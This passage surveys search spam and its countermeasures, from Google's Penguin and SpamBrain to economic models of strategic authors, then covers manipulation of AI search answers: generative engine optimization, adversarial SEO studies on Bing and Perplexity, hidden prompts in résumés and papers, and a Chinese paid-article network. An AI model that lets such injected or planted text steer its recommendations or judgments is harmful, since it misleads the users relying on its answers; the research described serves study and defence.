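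The first versions of Penguin demoted whole sites, and Google updated the list of affected sites only from time to time. An owner who had removed every bad link still had to wait for the next update, as did the owner of a site demoted by mistake or because a competitor had planted links to it. The gap between Penguin 3.0 in October 2014 and Penguin 4.0 in September 2016 was just under two years, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Penguin 4.0, The Real Time Penguin Algorithm Is Live* (2016).

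### Discounting instead of demotion

*Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (Illyes, 2016) announced two changes in Penguin 4.0. Google began updating Penguin's data continuously, so repairs usually took effect soon after Google next crawled the page. Penguin also began devaluing spam instead of lowering the whole site's ranking.

Suppose a shop can buy links for a price $m$, and they would bring in a profit $v$ if Google counted them. Google recognises them with probability $r$. Under discounting, buying the links pays on average if

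$$(1-r)\,v > m$$

Under demotion, the shop also risks an amount $H$, the honest profit it would lose while demoted, so buying pays only if

$$(1-r)\,v > m + rH$$

Suppose a shop pays $1,000 for links that would earn it $10,000 if Google counted them. If Google only ignores the bought links it detects, buying them loses money on average only when Google detects more than 90% of such purchases. If Google also demotes the shop, costing it $50,000, buying links loses money on average when Google detects more than 15%.

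An honest shop that Penguin demotes by mistake loses the same $50,000. If Penguin only discounts links, the shop loses just what the misjudged links were contributing, and links planted by a competitor do it no harm. Illyes accordingly said there was "less need" to disavow links because of Penguin, as Schwartz reported in *Google Penguin doesn’t penalize for bad links*.

When mistakes do less harm, Google can also act on weaker evidence, which should raise $r$ and restore some of the lost deterrence, though getting from 15% to 90% would be hard.

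Within weeks, some search marketers were talking about buying more links to see what they could get away with, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2016), and Illyes replied that Google was prepared. Nobody seems to have measured whether link buying rose. Continuous updates may also have helped link buyers, because they could see the effect of an experiment within days.

Google kept demotion as an option. Illyes warned that reviewers might still take harsher action against systematic spammers. In 2021 his colleague John Mueller described Google's treatment of bad links as "a mix of both" ignoring links and demoting sites (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Said The Penguin Algorithm May Not Just Ignore Links*, 2021). Google ignores the bad links it can isolate, but if it finds a very strong pattern across a site and cannot separate the bad links from the good, it may lose trust in the whole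 site. A shop therefore risks little more than the purchase price if it buys a few links, but it could still lose its ranking if it buys thousands.

Panda continued to demote sites. Google can ignore a bad link and rank the page on the remaining evidence, but ignoring a thin article would mean leaving it out of the results, because the article is what Google is ranking.

### SpamBrain

In 2018 Google launched SpamBrain, a machine-learning system for detecting spam, but did not name it publicly until 2022. Google (2022) credited it with finding nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020, and with cutting hacked spam by 70%. Google (2023) reported that it found five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021. SpamBrain had also become better at recognising spam on the crawler's first visit to a page, and Google never added the pages it caught this way to its index.

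In December 2022 Google began using its SpamBrain system against link spam, to detect both sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass links to others. The announcement said only that sites would lose any ranking credit from those links. Search Engine Roundtable (2022) noted Google's warning to site owners that fixing the problem might not improve their rankings, since the lost credit had never been deserved.

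By these figures, the number of spam sites Google detected grew nearly thirtyfold in two years. Some of that growth must come from better detection, and some may come from an increase in spam. The share of visits or searches that Google called spam-free stayed at "more than 99%" in its reports for 2020, 2021 and 2022. That would be a good result if it describes what users saw, but Google did not explain in the reports for 2021 and 2022 how it measured the share, and it is easy to count unrecognised spam as clean.

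The figure also depends on what Google counts as spam. Its report for 2021 used a separate heading to discuss product reviews that merely reworded the manufacturer's description, which it treated as content that narrowly avoids breaking the guidelines. A searcher who wanted a real review might find them as unhelpful as spam.

### The policies of March 2024

Google's older rule on mass-produced pages covered "automatically generated content". Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* that this rule became hard to apply once language models could write fluent text for almost nothing and a light edit could disguise the source. Google's Mueller said in April 2022 that machine-written text broke the rule, but in February 2023 Google announced that appropriate use of AI was acceptable.

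In November 2023 the marketer Jake Ward described what he called an "SEO heist". He took the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. Ward claimed 3.6 million visits. Rijo reports that Causal's traffic fell from about 610,000 visits in early October to 190,000 by mid-December. Google did not yet have a rule written for such cases, so its existing systems may have detected the articles, although the publicity could also have prompted someone at Google to look.

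In March 2024 Google replaced the old rule with its policy on scaled content abuse, under which it no longer matters how content is produced. Google has never published a number of pages or a publishing rate that triggers the policy. Elizabeth Tucker, a director of product management at Google, projected that the policies and ranking changes released that month would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 40%. Google, which both defined and counted that content, later put the reduction at 45%.

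The other two policies, on expired domains and site reputation, address a weakness that earlier changes probably made worse. Once Google judged pages partly by the site they were on and discounted easily obtained links, established domains with genuine links became more valuable. Spammers could buy a lapsed domain or rent space on an active one.

### Secret signals

When Google announced Penguin in 2012, it said it could not "divulge specific signals" because people would use them to game the results. Secrecy slows spammers down because they have to change a page, wait for the crawler and guess which of more than 200 signals changed its ranking. But a site owner who suspects a ranking mistake also has to guess at the cause, and researchers cannot check whether the software treats similar sites alike.

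In May 2024, the search specialists Rand Fishkin and Mike King published analyses of about 2,500 pages of leaked internal Google documentation. The pages described more than 14,000 attributes that Google's systems could store, including data on clicks and a measure of a site's authority. Google's representatives had for years played down or denied the use of such measures in ranking, so the leak gave people reason to doubt some of the company's public statements. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete or outdated information. The warning was reasonable, because the documents gave no weights and did not establish which attributes affected ranking. Outsiders therefore could not use them to calculate a page's position.

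A court has since ordered Google to disclose more useful information. In August 2024 the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The remedies require Google to give approved competitors certain data about each page in its index, including a spam score. Google does not have to share its algorithms or details of its ranking signals, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

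Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, objected in an affidavit that "fighting spam depends on obscurity" (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, 2026). Her main example was that spammers who buy or hack legitimate sites would learn from leaked scores which sites Google considered low-risk.

The example is realistic, since most of the doorways that led to counterfeit shops in *Search + Seizure* were hacked sites. But the harm depends on a leak from an approved competitor, and an old list would lose value as Google rescored the pages. Google also has a commercial reason to keep the data to itself, and Reid openly complained in her affidavit that competitors would gain an unfair advantage.

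Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to pause the data sharing while the case continued. The Justice Department and a group of states also appealed in February because they considered the remedies too weak. When the government filed its final brief on 21 October 2026, the appeals court had not scheduled oral argument.

### What researchers measured from outside

Researchers without access to Google's ranking signals can still collect and study its search results. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) did this for 7,392 product-review queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They chose product reviews because many reviewers earn commissions through affiliate links to shops, which gives them a reason to put more work into ranking highly than into testing products.

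The researchers collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They did this first on 24 August 2022, then about every two weeks from 26 October until September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses a simple word-based formula to rank pages from a fixed collection of 200 million popular web pages.

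| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% |
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| ChatNoir | 18% |
| The whole fixed collection | 2.35% |

On average, pages ranked nearer the top had more affiliate links and longer, more repetitive text. The correlation between position and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99, but each of the 20 data points was an average over a huge number of pages. The same measurements were nearly useless for predicting where an individual page would rank.

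The researchers also labelled the most frequent sites by hand. Spam made up 9% of them on Startpage, 23% on Bing and 31% on DuckDuckGo. The two labellers disagreed mostly about whether a site was a low-effort "review farm" or something better or worse, and settled these cases in the site's favour.

Over the year, spam sites often vanished from Startpage's results within two weeks of a Google update. The biggest drop followed two updates in August and September 2022, one against content written mainly for search engines and the other concerning product reviews. Bevendorff and colleagues collected no data between 24 August and 26 October, so they could not separate the two updates' effects. After later updates, the number of affiliate links fell again and then slowly rose. The researchers concluded that Google's updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect.

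Affiliate spam on Google had declined somewhat by the end of the study, so on that measure the answer to the paper's title was roughly "no". Vocabulary became steadily more repetitive on all the engines, which the researchers took as a sign of falling quality. Longer texts repeat more words, so page length could account for part of this.

Affiliate links are an imperfect measure of spam, since some of the most careful reviewers use them too. "Best" queries also attract far more marketing than most searches, so the percentages are weak evidence about Google as a whole. The study began in August 2022 and cannot show whether results were better in 2012 or whether the March 2024 policies worked.

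*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) covers a later period and a different set of queries. On average, 35.7% of the addresses returned for a query in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024. But the average quality of the domains in the results changed little over the study, during which Google completed three core updates (broad revisions of its ranking) and two spam updates. Scores for whole domains would miss a page with little useful content on a good site, and the researchers caution that averages may hide changes for particular kinds of query.

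### The spam updates of 2026

Google released spam updates in March, June, August and September 2026. The consultancy GSQi compares a spam update to a patch for spam that the main ranking system missed (*Google's August 2026 Spam Update*, 2026). The interval between updates had shrunk to 37 days by the autumn, according to Rijo's *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (2026).

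Google has sometimes named the types of spam an update targets. Its *October 2023 Spam Update* (2023) listed cloaking and hacked, auto-generated and scraped spam, which users had reported in languages such as Turkish and Vietnamese. Google announced no new policies and published no accompanying post for the August 2026 update, which began on 18 August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Begins Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update* (2026).

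Observers therefore had to infer the target from the sites that fell in the rankings, and many concluded that it was mass-produced AI text. GSQi's case studies included AI articles, pages generated from a template and a database, and affiliate sites with little content of their own. Search Engine Journal's *Reports Indicate Google’s Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (2026) collected similar accounts. One person in Japan thought that fully automated sites had all dropped, while sites that had been run by hand before being automated sometimes survived. He admitted that his sample was small, and other site owners said their AI content had gained.

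The company SE Ranking did a larger count, which Be Found Online reported in *Google August 2026 Spam Update Explained* (2026). Of the pages in the top ten before the update, 16.71% fell out of the top 100, compared with 9.2% in a similar period without a confirmed update. The update clearly had an effect, but the count does not separate AI text from other content.

Google had also recently published research on a Scalable Cluster Termination System, designed to remove whole networks of AI-generated spam. Montti (2026), in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, concluded from this research that filters judging the content of individual pages may no longer be enough. Stitched sentences that appeared elsewhere on the web had helped expose the German spammer of 2002. A language model can write new sentences for every page, so the connections between sites are better evidence. Any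 claim that Google used the system in August would be a guess.

Later updates became harder to measure. Companies track rankings by sending Google large numbers of automated searches, and since September 2026 Google has reportedly replaced some of the real results with social media and forum sites when it suspects a program is doing this. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade reports that put the share of altered pages at 8% for one tracker and between 5% and 20% across several. If so, Google is doing to the trackers roughly what cloakers do to its crawler. One company, Semrush, dated the problem to late summer, so it may also have affected some counts for the August update.

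A core update followed on 10 November. Southern (2026), in *Google's November 2026 Core Update Starts Rolling Out*, reported that Google called it a regular update. Taylor (2026), in *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, compared it to Panda because sections of sites built from templates had lost visibility. He advised owners to look for such losses in Search Console, where Google reports a site's own search traffic, instead of relying on the trackers.

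## Models of authors who respond to a ranking, 2010 to 2026

Spammers made the keywords meta tag worthless for ranking, but links remained useful despite link farms. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models that help explain the difference. In these models, the evaluator chooses how to score, and the evaluated parties respond in the way that benefits them most. The researchers then look for an equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

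### Optimization that corrects mistakes

Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, asked whether optimization can improve search results even when it does nothing for the pages themselves. In their model, two sites compete for a single unpaid link. The search engine cannot observe quality directly, so it gives site $i$ the score

$$s_i = q_i + \alpha e_i + \varepsilon_i$$

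Here $q_i$ is the site's quality, $e_i$ is its effort on optimization, $\alpha$ is the effect of each unit of effort, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random measurement error. The site with the higher score wins the link, which is worth $v_i$ to it. Effort costs $e_i^2/2$, so each extra unit costs more than the last, and the expected profit is

$$\pi_i = v_i \Pr(s_i > s_j) - \frac{e_i^2}{2}$$

In equilibrium, a site's effort is proportional to $v_i$, so the site that values visitors more buys the bigger boost. Suppose one site is better by 2 points, the error on each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5, and $\alpha$ is 1. The model then gives these results:

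| Value of the link to the better site | Value to the worse site | Chance that the better site wins |
|---|---|---|
| Any (no optimization) | Any (no optimization) | 68% |
| 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 50 | 50 | 68% |
| 10 | 60 | 32% |

Without optimization, measurement error puts the worse site first about a third of the time. If the better site also earns more from each visitor, its owner outspends the rival, which corrects many of these mistakes. If the worse site earns more, as a scam might, optimization makes the ranking worse than chance. Berman and Katona proved more generally that a moderate amount of optimization improves the ranking when quality and value are perfectly correlated, and harms it when they are perfectly opposed.

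The third row of the table shows how optimization can waste money. Each site spends 8, but the two boosts cancel out and the ranking is no better than before. Still, either site would be worse off if it alone stopped. If the worse site did, its chance of winning would fall from 32% to 8%, and it would lose 12 to save 8.

In an earlier paper, *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Rankings*, Berman and Katona (2010) compared this contest to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. They found that sites may spend too little on content as a result, particularly if good content is expensive. In the 2013 model, when optimization has only a small effect on scores, a site can profit from it only if it is better than its rival and values the link more than twice as much.

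The result changes when both sites can afford an advertisement and users lose little by clicking again. Optimization then favours the better site even when the worse one earns more per visitor. Users who land on the worse site keep looking and find the better one through its advertisement, so the top unpaid link is worth nothing to the worse site. The better site still wants that link because it can then stop paying for the advertisement. The search engine loses this income, and Berman and Katona suggest that this is why search companies oppose optimization so strongly. The finding about income seems fragile, because Berman and Katona concluded in a 2011 revision of the earlier paper that optimization often raises a search engine's revenue.

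The advertising result also holds only if users recognise a bad site and move on, and buyers of fake antivirus software evidently did not. A person who asks an AI assistant for one recommendation may never see an alternative to compare it with.

Two other assumptions look doubtful for AI judges. There is less reason to expect the best candidates to try hardest, because an unqualified applicant may want a job just as much as a qualified one. And if a hidden prompt takes everyone the same few minutes to add, the effort people put into manipulation is a poor indicator of how much they value winning.

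### Raising the bar

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues studied an evaluator who accepts or rejects applicants. In one of their examples, a school notices that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads and store them in the attic.

In the model, the evaluator publishes a rule. Applicants then change their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The evaluator knows these costs and wants to classify applicants correctly according to their original features.

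Suppose acceptance is worth $V$ and each faked point costs $k$. An applicant can then afford to fake up to $V/k$ points. To accept only people whose true score is at least $b$, the evaluator should set the pass mark at

$$b' = b + \frac{V}{k}$$

Suppose applicants gain 10 from passing, lose 5 for each point they fake, and are willing to fake even if they only break even. They will then fake up to two points. If the pass mark is 70, applicants who deserve 68 or 69 get in. If the evaluator raises the mark to 72, those applicants no longer get in, and everyone accepted deserves at least 70.

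The evaluator now makes no mistakes, but qualified applicants near the bar have to fake points to pass. Someone with a true score of 71 has to spend 5 on faking one point, and someone with 70 has to spend 10 on faking two. Those too honest to fake fail. Hardt and colleagues measure the evaluator's success by accuracy alone, so these costs do not count against the rule.

If a faked point costs only 0.01, the same prize pays for 1,000 faked points. Everyone can then reach the maximum on a 100-point scale, so everyone passes at any attainable pass mark and the score carries no information. A ranking therefore remains informative despite manipulation if the number of points people can afford to fake is small compared with the real differences between them.

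When applicants have several features, and each takes a fixed amount of money or effort per unit to increase, the evaluator can weight every feature by that amount without losing accuracy. A feature that takes no money or effort to change gets no weight, which is how Google came to treat the keywords meta tag.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam-review data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method classified reviews more accurately than a standard one, even when they assumed only a little gaming and got the costs of gaming partly wrong. When those costs are more complicated, finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally infeasible. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning no small change would improve them. Both are worst-case results, so an evaluator may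 still find a good rule in practice.

The model assumes that every applicant who would gain by faking does so. Suppose instead that only 1% of them do, which is about the share of résumés in which Duke University reported hidden instructions. If there are 100 applicants at each true score from 68 to 71, a pass mark of 70 lets in 2 unqualified people. A mark of 72 keeps them out but rejects 198 qualified people who did not fake. Hardt and colleagues found that compromises between their method and a standard one often worked very well, and an evaluator with mostly honest applicants would probably want to stay close to the standard one.

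Prompt injection is a more serious problem for the model, because the effort it takes need not rise with the number of points gained. If one sentence can move a paper from 4 to 9 as easily as from 6 to 7, the evaluator cannot keep weak papers out by slightly raising the acceptance threshold. It has to make the sentence ineffective or deter authors from trying it.

### When the best page should not always come first

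A ranking also affects what people choose to write about. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, argue that this effect has consequences well beyond fighting spam. Search engines traditionally rank pages by how likely they are to be relevant, a rule called the probability ranking principle. This gives users the best results from the pages that already exist. But Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, proved that the principle can give worse results than other methods once authors respond to the ranking.

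Suppose a chef and a baker can each write one page, about either bread or soup, and equally many people search for each topic. The chef could write a bread page of quality 100 or a soup page of quality 99. The baker could write a bread page of quality 98 but knows nothing about soup. An author's reward equals the quality of the page if it ranks first for its topic, and is zero otherwise.

If the engine always puts the best page first, the chef writes about bread and earns 100. The baker cannot win on either topic, and people looking for soup find nothing useful. If the engine instead picks at random between pages of similar quality, the chef can expect only 50 when both authors write about bread, so the chef switches to soup and earns 99. Bread readers then get a page of quality 98 instead of 100, and soup readers get one of quality 99 instead of nothing.

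Ben Basat and colleagues proposed tossing a coin to decide which page ranks first when the worse page is at least about 68% as good as the better one. With two authors, the best possible total quality is then at most 1.683 times what readers get in equilibrium. The ratio can be almost 2 when the best page always ranks first.

Random ranking can also help when the authors are equally skilled. Suppose 70 of every 100 searches are for bread and 30 are for soup, and a page that covers both is worth 90% as much to a reader as a specialised one. Under relevance ranking, both authors write only about bread and get 35 searches each. An author who added soup would lose the bread searches and get only the 30 soup searches, which count as 27 at the lower value. If the engine randomly puts the combined page first for about a third of bread searches, one author can cover both topics, and each author gets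 the equivalent of about 47 searches. But if combined pages are much less useful than specialised ones, no ranking method can guarantee a better result than relevance ranking.

Relevance ranking may also lead authors to keep changing their documents indefinitely. *The Search for Stability* (2023) describes a contest between two publishers in which at least one can always gain by changing a document, and proposes ranking functions that avoid this. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) showed that a stable outcome need not exist when authors compete over several queries at once.

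Ben Basat and colleagues assume that the engine has correct information about each page's topic and quality, and that authors profit only when they satisfy readers. If an author can mislead an AI judge about quality, the coin toss becomes a weakness, because a useless page that appears 68% as good as the best one would come first half the time.

### When every seller manipulates

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, found that sellers who manipulate AI recommendations face a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller does better by manipulating, whatever the others do, but they all end up worse off than if none of them had.

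The researchers first showed that a single seller could gain from manipulation. Bing's AI search recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time in competition with real brands. After the researchers manipulated the camera's page, the rate rose to 59.4%, just above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

The researchers then asked Bing and Perplexity, another AI search engine, to choose among four invented products, and varied how many of the sellers manipulated their pages. A seller who had not yet manipulated its page gained by doing so, no matter how many others already had. But as more sellers did it, all of them were recommended less often than when nobody did. When Perplexity used the model Claude 3 Opus, it often refused to recommend anything after encountering several manipulated pages.

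In Berman and Katona's model, some site always wins the link, even if the sites waste money competing for it. An AI judge can decline to choose, and then no seller wins. Nestaas and colleagues usually told the systems to search the researchers' own site, and they tested products from 2024, so the rates they measured are a poor guide to current systems. The incentive to manipulate could persist as long as manipulation sometimes works.

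Sellers who compete repeatedly might restrain themselves for fear of retaliation. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, modelled two sellers who share a market equally until one attacks, after which both attack forever. Restraint is worthwhile if

$$\delta \ge \frac{p - 2c}{p + (1-\beta)p^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the value a seller puts on a dollar in the next period compared with a dollar now. An attack succeeds with probability $p$ and costs a fraction $c$ of the market. If both attacks succeed, users lose trust and only a fraction $\beta$ of the market's value remains.

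Suppose the market is worth $100 per period, an attack costs $5, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Each seller earns $50 when neither attacks.

| Success rate of attacks | Lone attacker earns | Each earns if both attack | Lowest $\delta$ for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $90 | $12.60 | 0.52 |
| 50% | $70 | $35 | 0.57 |
| 10% | $50 | $44.60 | 0 |

A defence that cuts the success rate of attacks from 90% to 50% makes it slightly harder for sellers to keep refraining from them, because a market in which everyone attacks would hurt sellers less. Cutting the rate to 10% removes the incentive to attack, because a seller who attacks alone gains no more than the attack costs.

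Most businesses value next month's dollar at far more than 57 cents, so by this calculation they should nearly always refrain from attacking. But this restraint depends on sellers being able to see who attacked. Hu assumes that they can, but acknowledges that real sellers mostly see rankings, citations and visits, which makes restraint harder. A hidden prompt also conceals the attack from competitors who look at the page. Penalties from the evaluator, as in the earlier calculation of when cheating is profitable, do not depend on sellers watching each other.

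Job applicants have even less reason to fear retaliation, because they compete with strangers whom they may never face again.

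## Manipulation of AI answers in search, 2023 to 2026

Nestaas and colleagues usually told the AI search engines which site to read, so the sellers in their experiments only had to influence what the model wrote. On the open web, a seller first has to get the search engine to retrieve their page.

### How an AI answer is made

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten AI search systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, answer questions. A language model first interprets the user's question and decides whether to search the web. It usually rewrites the question as one or more search queries. The system sends these queries to a search engine or looks them up in its own index, scores the pages that come back, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A language model then reads those pages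 and writes an answer that links to some of them.

Anyone who wants to change the answer therefore has to get text retrieved and then have it influence the summary. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call text for the first purpose a retrieval booster, $b$, and text for the second a ranking shifter, $c$. To promote a product $t$, each should make one of these averages as large as possible:

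$$J_{\text{boost}}(b) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\text{Sim}(q,b)\big], \qquad J_{\text{shift}}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[U(q,t;C(q))\big]$$

Here $q$ is a query users might ask, and $\text{Sim}$ measures how closely the booster matches it. $C(q)$ is the text the model reads before answering, and $U$ measures the change in the product's prominence in the answer. A chair company might use "Which office chair is best for back pain?" as a booster and follow it with a paragraph praising its own chair. The paragraph can affect the answer only if $C(q)$ includes it.

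$\text{Sim}$ can be a word-matching formula similar to TF-IDF, so boosting closely resembles keyword stuffing. The shifter is newer, because the search engines of the 1990s did not generate text.

A high position in ordinary search results does not guarantee a place in the AI answer. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries in December 2025. Google showed an AI Overview, a summary above its ordinary results, for 51.5% of the 5,000 queries that represented real users' searches. The Overviews and Google's first page each listed about nine sources, but on average 18% of the combined list, or about three sources, appeared in both. For shopping keywords the overlap was 8%, or about one source.

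### The first GEO studies

Generative engine optimization got its name from a paper by Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, who began it in 2023 and presented it at a conference in 2024. They had a language model rewrite web pages, for instance by adding statistics, citations and technical terms. According to Li and colleagues, the rewritten pages became substantially more visible in AI answers.

Aggarwal's team and most of their successors gave the rewritten page directly to the model. According to *SAGEO Arena* (2026), these studies assumed without testing that a page would still reach the model after the rewrite. A change that makes a page more persuasive could also make it a worse match for the query.

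Companies that sell GEO services cannot make this assumption. Wen and colleagues found that these companies write text to be both retrieved and used in the summary, post it on outside sites such as Reddit, and repeatedly query live systems to see which pages they cite. Wen and colleagues compared these practices with five academic studies, of which only the one by Nestaas and colleagues used live search engines.

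### Testing old spam on new systems

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether older search spam still works. They first searched Google for 11,800 terms and ran detectors from earlier studies on the top 50 results to collect spam that had succeeded there. To detect cloaking, they used the method of Dagger, the 2011 system.

They selected 200 pages for each of five techniques: keyword stuffing, link farms, cloaking, redirection and "semantic confusion". Redirection exploits a flaw in a reputable site to send its visitors elsewhere. Semantic confusion mixes an illegal promotion into copied legitimate text, much as weaving did 20 years earlier.

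The researchers then put the 1,000 matching queries to nine AI search systems, three times each. The first step, interpreting the question, stopped 15.7% of the attempts. Retrieval stopped 98.2% of those that remained, and the summarising step stopped 85.2% of the rest. About 60 of the 27,000 attempts (0.22%) produced an answer that linked to the spam page. Keyword stuffing did not work on any system.

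These numbers probably overstate how well AI search recognises spam. Chen and colleagues counted a page as blocked at retrieval if it was missing from the retrieved sources, whatever the reason. If a system retrieved nine pages, all from Google's top 50, an average page from that top 50 would be missing 82% of the time, even if it were honest. The main test had no comparison group of honest pages, so it cannot show how much of the 98.2% was due to filtering.

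Some of the protection was also accidental. ChatGPT did not search the web for 75.8% of the queries, and in more than two-thirds of those cases it had mistaken the search term for a statement. When the researchers sent the systems' rewritten queries to Google, 98.16% did not return the original spam page. The spam evidently depended on the exact wording of a query, and spammers can adapt to the rewriting.

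Chen and colleagues tested newer techniques by building 450 websites, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product. They used seven techniques designed for AI search on 50 sites each, semantic confusion on another 50, and no optimization on the remaining 50. The researchers then asked the systems for recommendations, limited to their own domain, and repeated the question ten times.

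The most successful technique was halving the average paragraph length. On Perplexity, sites with short paragraphs made up 28% of the test sites retrieved and 37.5% of those in the final answers. Unoptimized sites made up 7% of those retrieved and none of those in the final answers. The second most successful technique adapted keyword stuffing by filling a page with the queries a model was likely to produce when it rewrote the user's question, rather than with the user's own words.

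*Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) and Li and colleagues both cite this research as showing that engines filter out older spam at retrieval, while text aimed at the model still gets through. The evidence that such text gets through is weak. The test sites competed only with each other, so they never had to outrank real pages. The percentages are shares of all successes, not success rates. Perplexity's figures for final answers are all multiples of 12.5%, so they may represent as few as eight cases. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the test pages. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o mini, and the researchers left out prompt injection.

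It is also debatable whether short paragraphs are manipulation at all, since many editors recommend them to human writers.

### One false page

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried to manipulate AI answers on the live web. He posted an article on his personal website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs, ranked himself first, and cited a made-up contest in South Dakota. He told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating his claims to people who asked within 24 hours. He also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping, and Google's AI Overview described them as real.

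Germain's page had almost no competition, so he did not need hidden text or purchased links. Dumping worked for obscure search terms because few pages competed for them either. Germain's test doesn't show that one page could change an answer about a subject with thousands of good sources.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published an article declaring herself the champion of a later contest, but the AI answer still named Germain. He thought this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had repeated his claim by then, although the BBC article explained that it was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can make AI answers more likely to repeat it, much as a link from a hostile review raises a page's PageRank, but this is a guess from a single case.

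Germain also found AI answers about health products and personal finance that relied on companies' promotional material. In ordinary search results, a reader can see that a glowing review comes from the company's own site. An AI answer may link to its source, but Germain noted that few people click on the link.

People can also plant recommendations on sites they do not own. Researchers at Cornell Tech found that a comment on a community page can change what AI research tools recommend, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*.

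### A network of paid articles

In China, companies sell such placements on a large scale. For *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first paid a GEO company to publish two articles about a business that did not exist. They looked up the accounts that posted the articles, noted the other clients those accounts promoted, and searched for those clients' names to find more accounts. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles with other accounts, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

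By October 2026, researchers had found 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. About 96% of the articles for lesser-known clients advertised ordinary goods and services, such as skincare and exam courses. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly promotions for gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed pharmacies.

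The accounts often looked like news outlets or experts, but the median account on Bilibili, the study's main platform, had nine followers, so the articles were apparently meant for search engines and AI assistants. Ranked lists that put the client first grew from 16% of the main Bilibili accounts' promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search.

Tang and colleagues then put nine shopping and service questions to nine assistants and traced the 1,580 pages that they cited. The share from the network depends on how strictly one attributes a page:

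| Assistant | Written by a network account | Also counting likely copies | Also counting any page that names the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| All nine | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |

The last column includes genuine coverage, so it is an upper limit. Wenxin's share is high because Baidu also runs Baijiahao, one of the three platforms, and Wenxin took 27% of its citations from there. The network used the reputation of a large platform to get its articles retrieved, as publishers of "parasite SEO" do with newspapers.

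It is less clear whether the articles changed the recommendations. In a second test, with 14 other clients, the answers named the client 52% of the time and the leading brand in the category 68% of the time, but those clients may already have been well known. Clients that published more articles were not named more often. Rival clients' articles might cancel each other out, as in the sellers' prisoner's dilemma, but the study did not test this.

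The best evidence of influence comes from one client, a bicycle brand. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles about it. Many described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the brand as king. Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers, but Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to advertising.

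The network also adapted to publicity. In March 2026 a national consumer-rights programme showed a GEO service getting assistants to recommend a fictitious product. The programme used ranked lists as its example. These lists fell from 50% of the main Bilibili accounts' promotional articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, and articles that posed a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall.

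### Google's policy change of May 2026

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the opening sentence of its spam policies, according to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old sentence defined spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems "into ranking content highly". The new version replaces this phrase with "into featuring content prominently" and adds manipulating "generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example. An AI answer isn't a ranked list, so a spammer could have argued that the old definition didn't cover manipulating one.

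Google's *Latest documentation updates* (2026) called the change a clarification, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) noted that it added no new rules. In late November, the detailed rules still defined cloaking, link spam and scaled content abuse by the aim of manipulating search rankings. Someone who cloaks a page only to get it into an AI Overview would fit the new opening sentence but not the literal rule on cloaking. Google would probably act anyway, since it reserves the right to penalise practices it has not listed.

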